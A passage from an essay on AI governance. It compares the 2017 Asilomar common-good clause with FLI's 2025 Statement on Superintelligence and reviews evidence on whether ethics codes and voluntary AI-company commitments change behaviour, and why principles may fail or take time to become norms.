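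Under the clause, a developer may go ahead if it has the right purpose. Under the statement, nobody may go ahead yet, whatever their purpose. The two can give opposite answers:

| Project | Common good clause (2017) | Statement on Superintelligence (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Built for everyone, but scientists disagree about its safety | Could pass | Fails |
| Built for everyone and safe, but most people oppose it | Could pass, if it serves ideals they share | Fails |
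| Safe and popular, but built for one country | Fails | Could pass |

The last row depends on which public has to agree. A superintelligence that served only Americans might be very popular in the United States, and the statement does not specify a worldwide vote. If the whole world had to agree, people would presumably want something in return, so the condition would partly serve the clause's purpose of benefiting all humanity.

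The statement's conditions are easier to check than the clause's, because a survey can roughly measure scientific opinion and public support but can't establish what a company's directors intend. When FLI polled 2,000 American adults in 2025, 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The statement also does not depend on the developer's good faith, whereas a selfish developer can simply claim to comply with the clause.

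FLI has not withdrawn the clause, which is compatible with its call for a ban on superintelligence. A government could prohibit superintelligence now and require any later project to serve all humanity. But an organisation that thought the 2017 clause was restraining developers would have had less reason to ask for a ban.

### Do pledges change behaviour?

Nobody appears to have measured the effect of the Asilomar principles, but there is some evidence about similar texts. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios that each required an ethical decision. Only some participants saw the code first. The researchers found no statistically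 significant difference on any scenario, among either the students or the professionals.

This result is discouraging but limited. If the professionals were divided evenly, each group had only about 50 people, so the study could easily have missed a small effect. The participants also read the code once, and had not helped to write it or signed it in front of their colleagues. People who vote on a principle and sign it may take it more seriously. On the other hand, the code should have been easy to follow in the study, because the decisions were hypothetical and required no sacrifice.

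Between 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration on matters such as testing and security. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and a colleague scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

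A company might score low because it does good work in secret, and a high score doesn't prove that the pledge had any effect, because the company might have done the same without it. The method could hardly work for the common good clause, since no disclosure would count as complying with it.

Specific pledges also give critics a way to challenge a company's conduct. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Hassabis's laboratory, Google DeepMind, of breaking a commitment it had made at a summit in Seoul the year before. They complained that it had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without promptly publishing full information about safety testing. Google maintained that it was keeping its commitments. Whoever was right, the laboratory had to answer its critics because they could compare its conduct with a specific promise, which the common good clause does not contain.

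Joshua Greene told Conn in 2017 that principles have to be general enough for people to agree on them but specific enough that they are "not just completely empty". The 90% threshold at Asilomar favoured agreement over specificity.

### Why principles fail, and whether they need more time

Brent Mittelstadt, an Oxford ethicist, argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) that AI ethics had borrowed its approach from medicine without the conditions that make it work there. Doctors share the aim of improving the patient's health and have a duty to put the patient first. They have a long professional history that shows what good conduct means in practice, and tested ways of turning principles into decisions. A doctor who behaves badly can lose the right to practise. These conditions are much weaker in AI development, where developers' duties to their employer can conflict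 with the public interest.

Mittelstadt's argument applies especially well to the common good clause. The clause asks a developer to treat all humanity somewhat as a doctor treats a patient, but company directors owe their legal duties mainly to the company. Nobody has experience of building superintelligence for everyone, and there is no register from which a laboratory could be struck off for building it for only some people. OpenAI's reversal in 2025 also supports his argument, because it happened where there was a legal duty and an official who could enforce it.

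So far no national government seems to have adopted the clause, though its defenders can answer that norms take time. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), by the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, describes how a few people first promote a norm, then states adopt it in growing numbers, and finally people take it for granted. They found that the rapid spread rarely begins before about a third of all states, or more than 60 today, have accepted the norm. It may therefore be too early to judge the clause after less than ten years, but it still seems far from that threshold.

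Some principles have become law much faster. In 1963 the United Nations General Assembly declared that states should explore and use outer space for the benefit of all mankind. The declaration was not a treaty, but the Outer Space Treaty made a similar promise binding in 1967. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined while racing each other to the Moon, so such an agreement is possible during a race. However, governments wrote the declaration, and neither superpower could be sure of staying ahead.

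Bostrom's case for an early norm depends on that kind of uncertainty, but Trump already believes the United States is leading in AI "by a lot", as he said after the Shenzhen summit.
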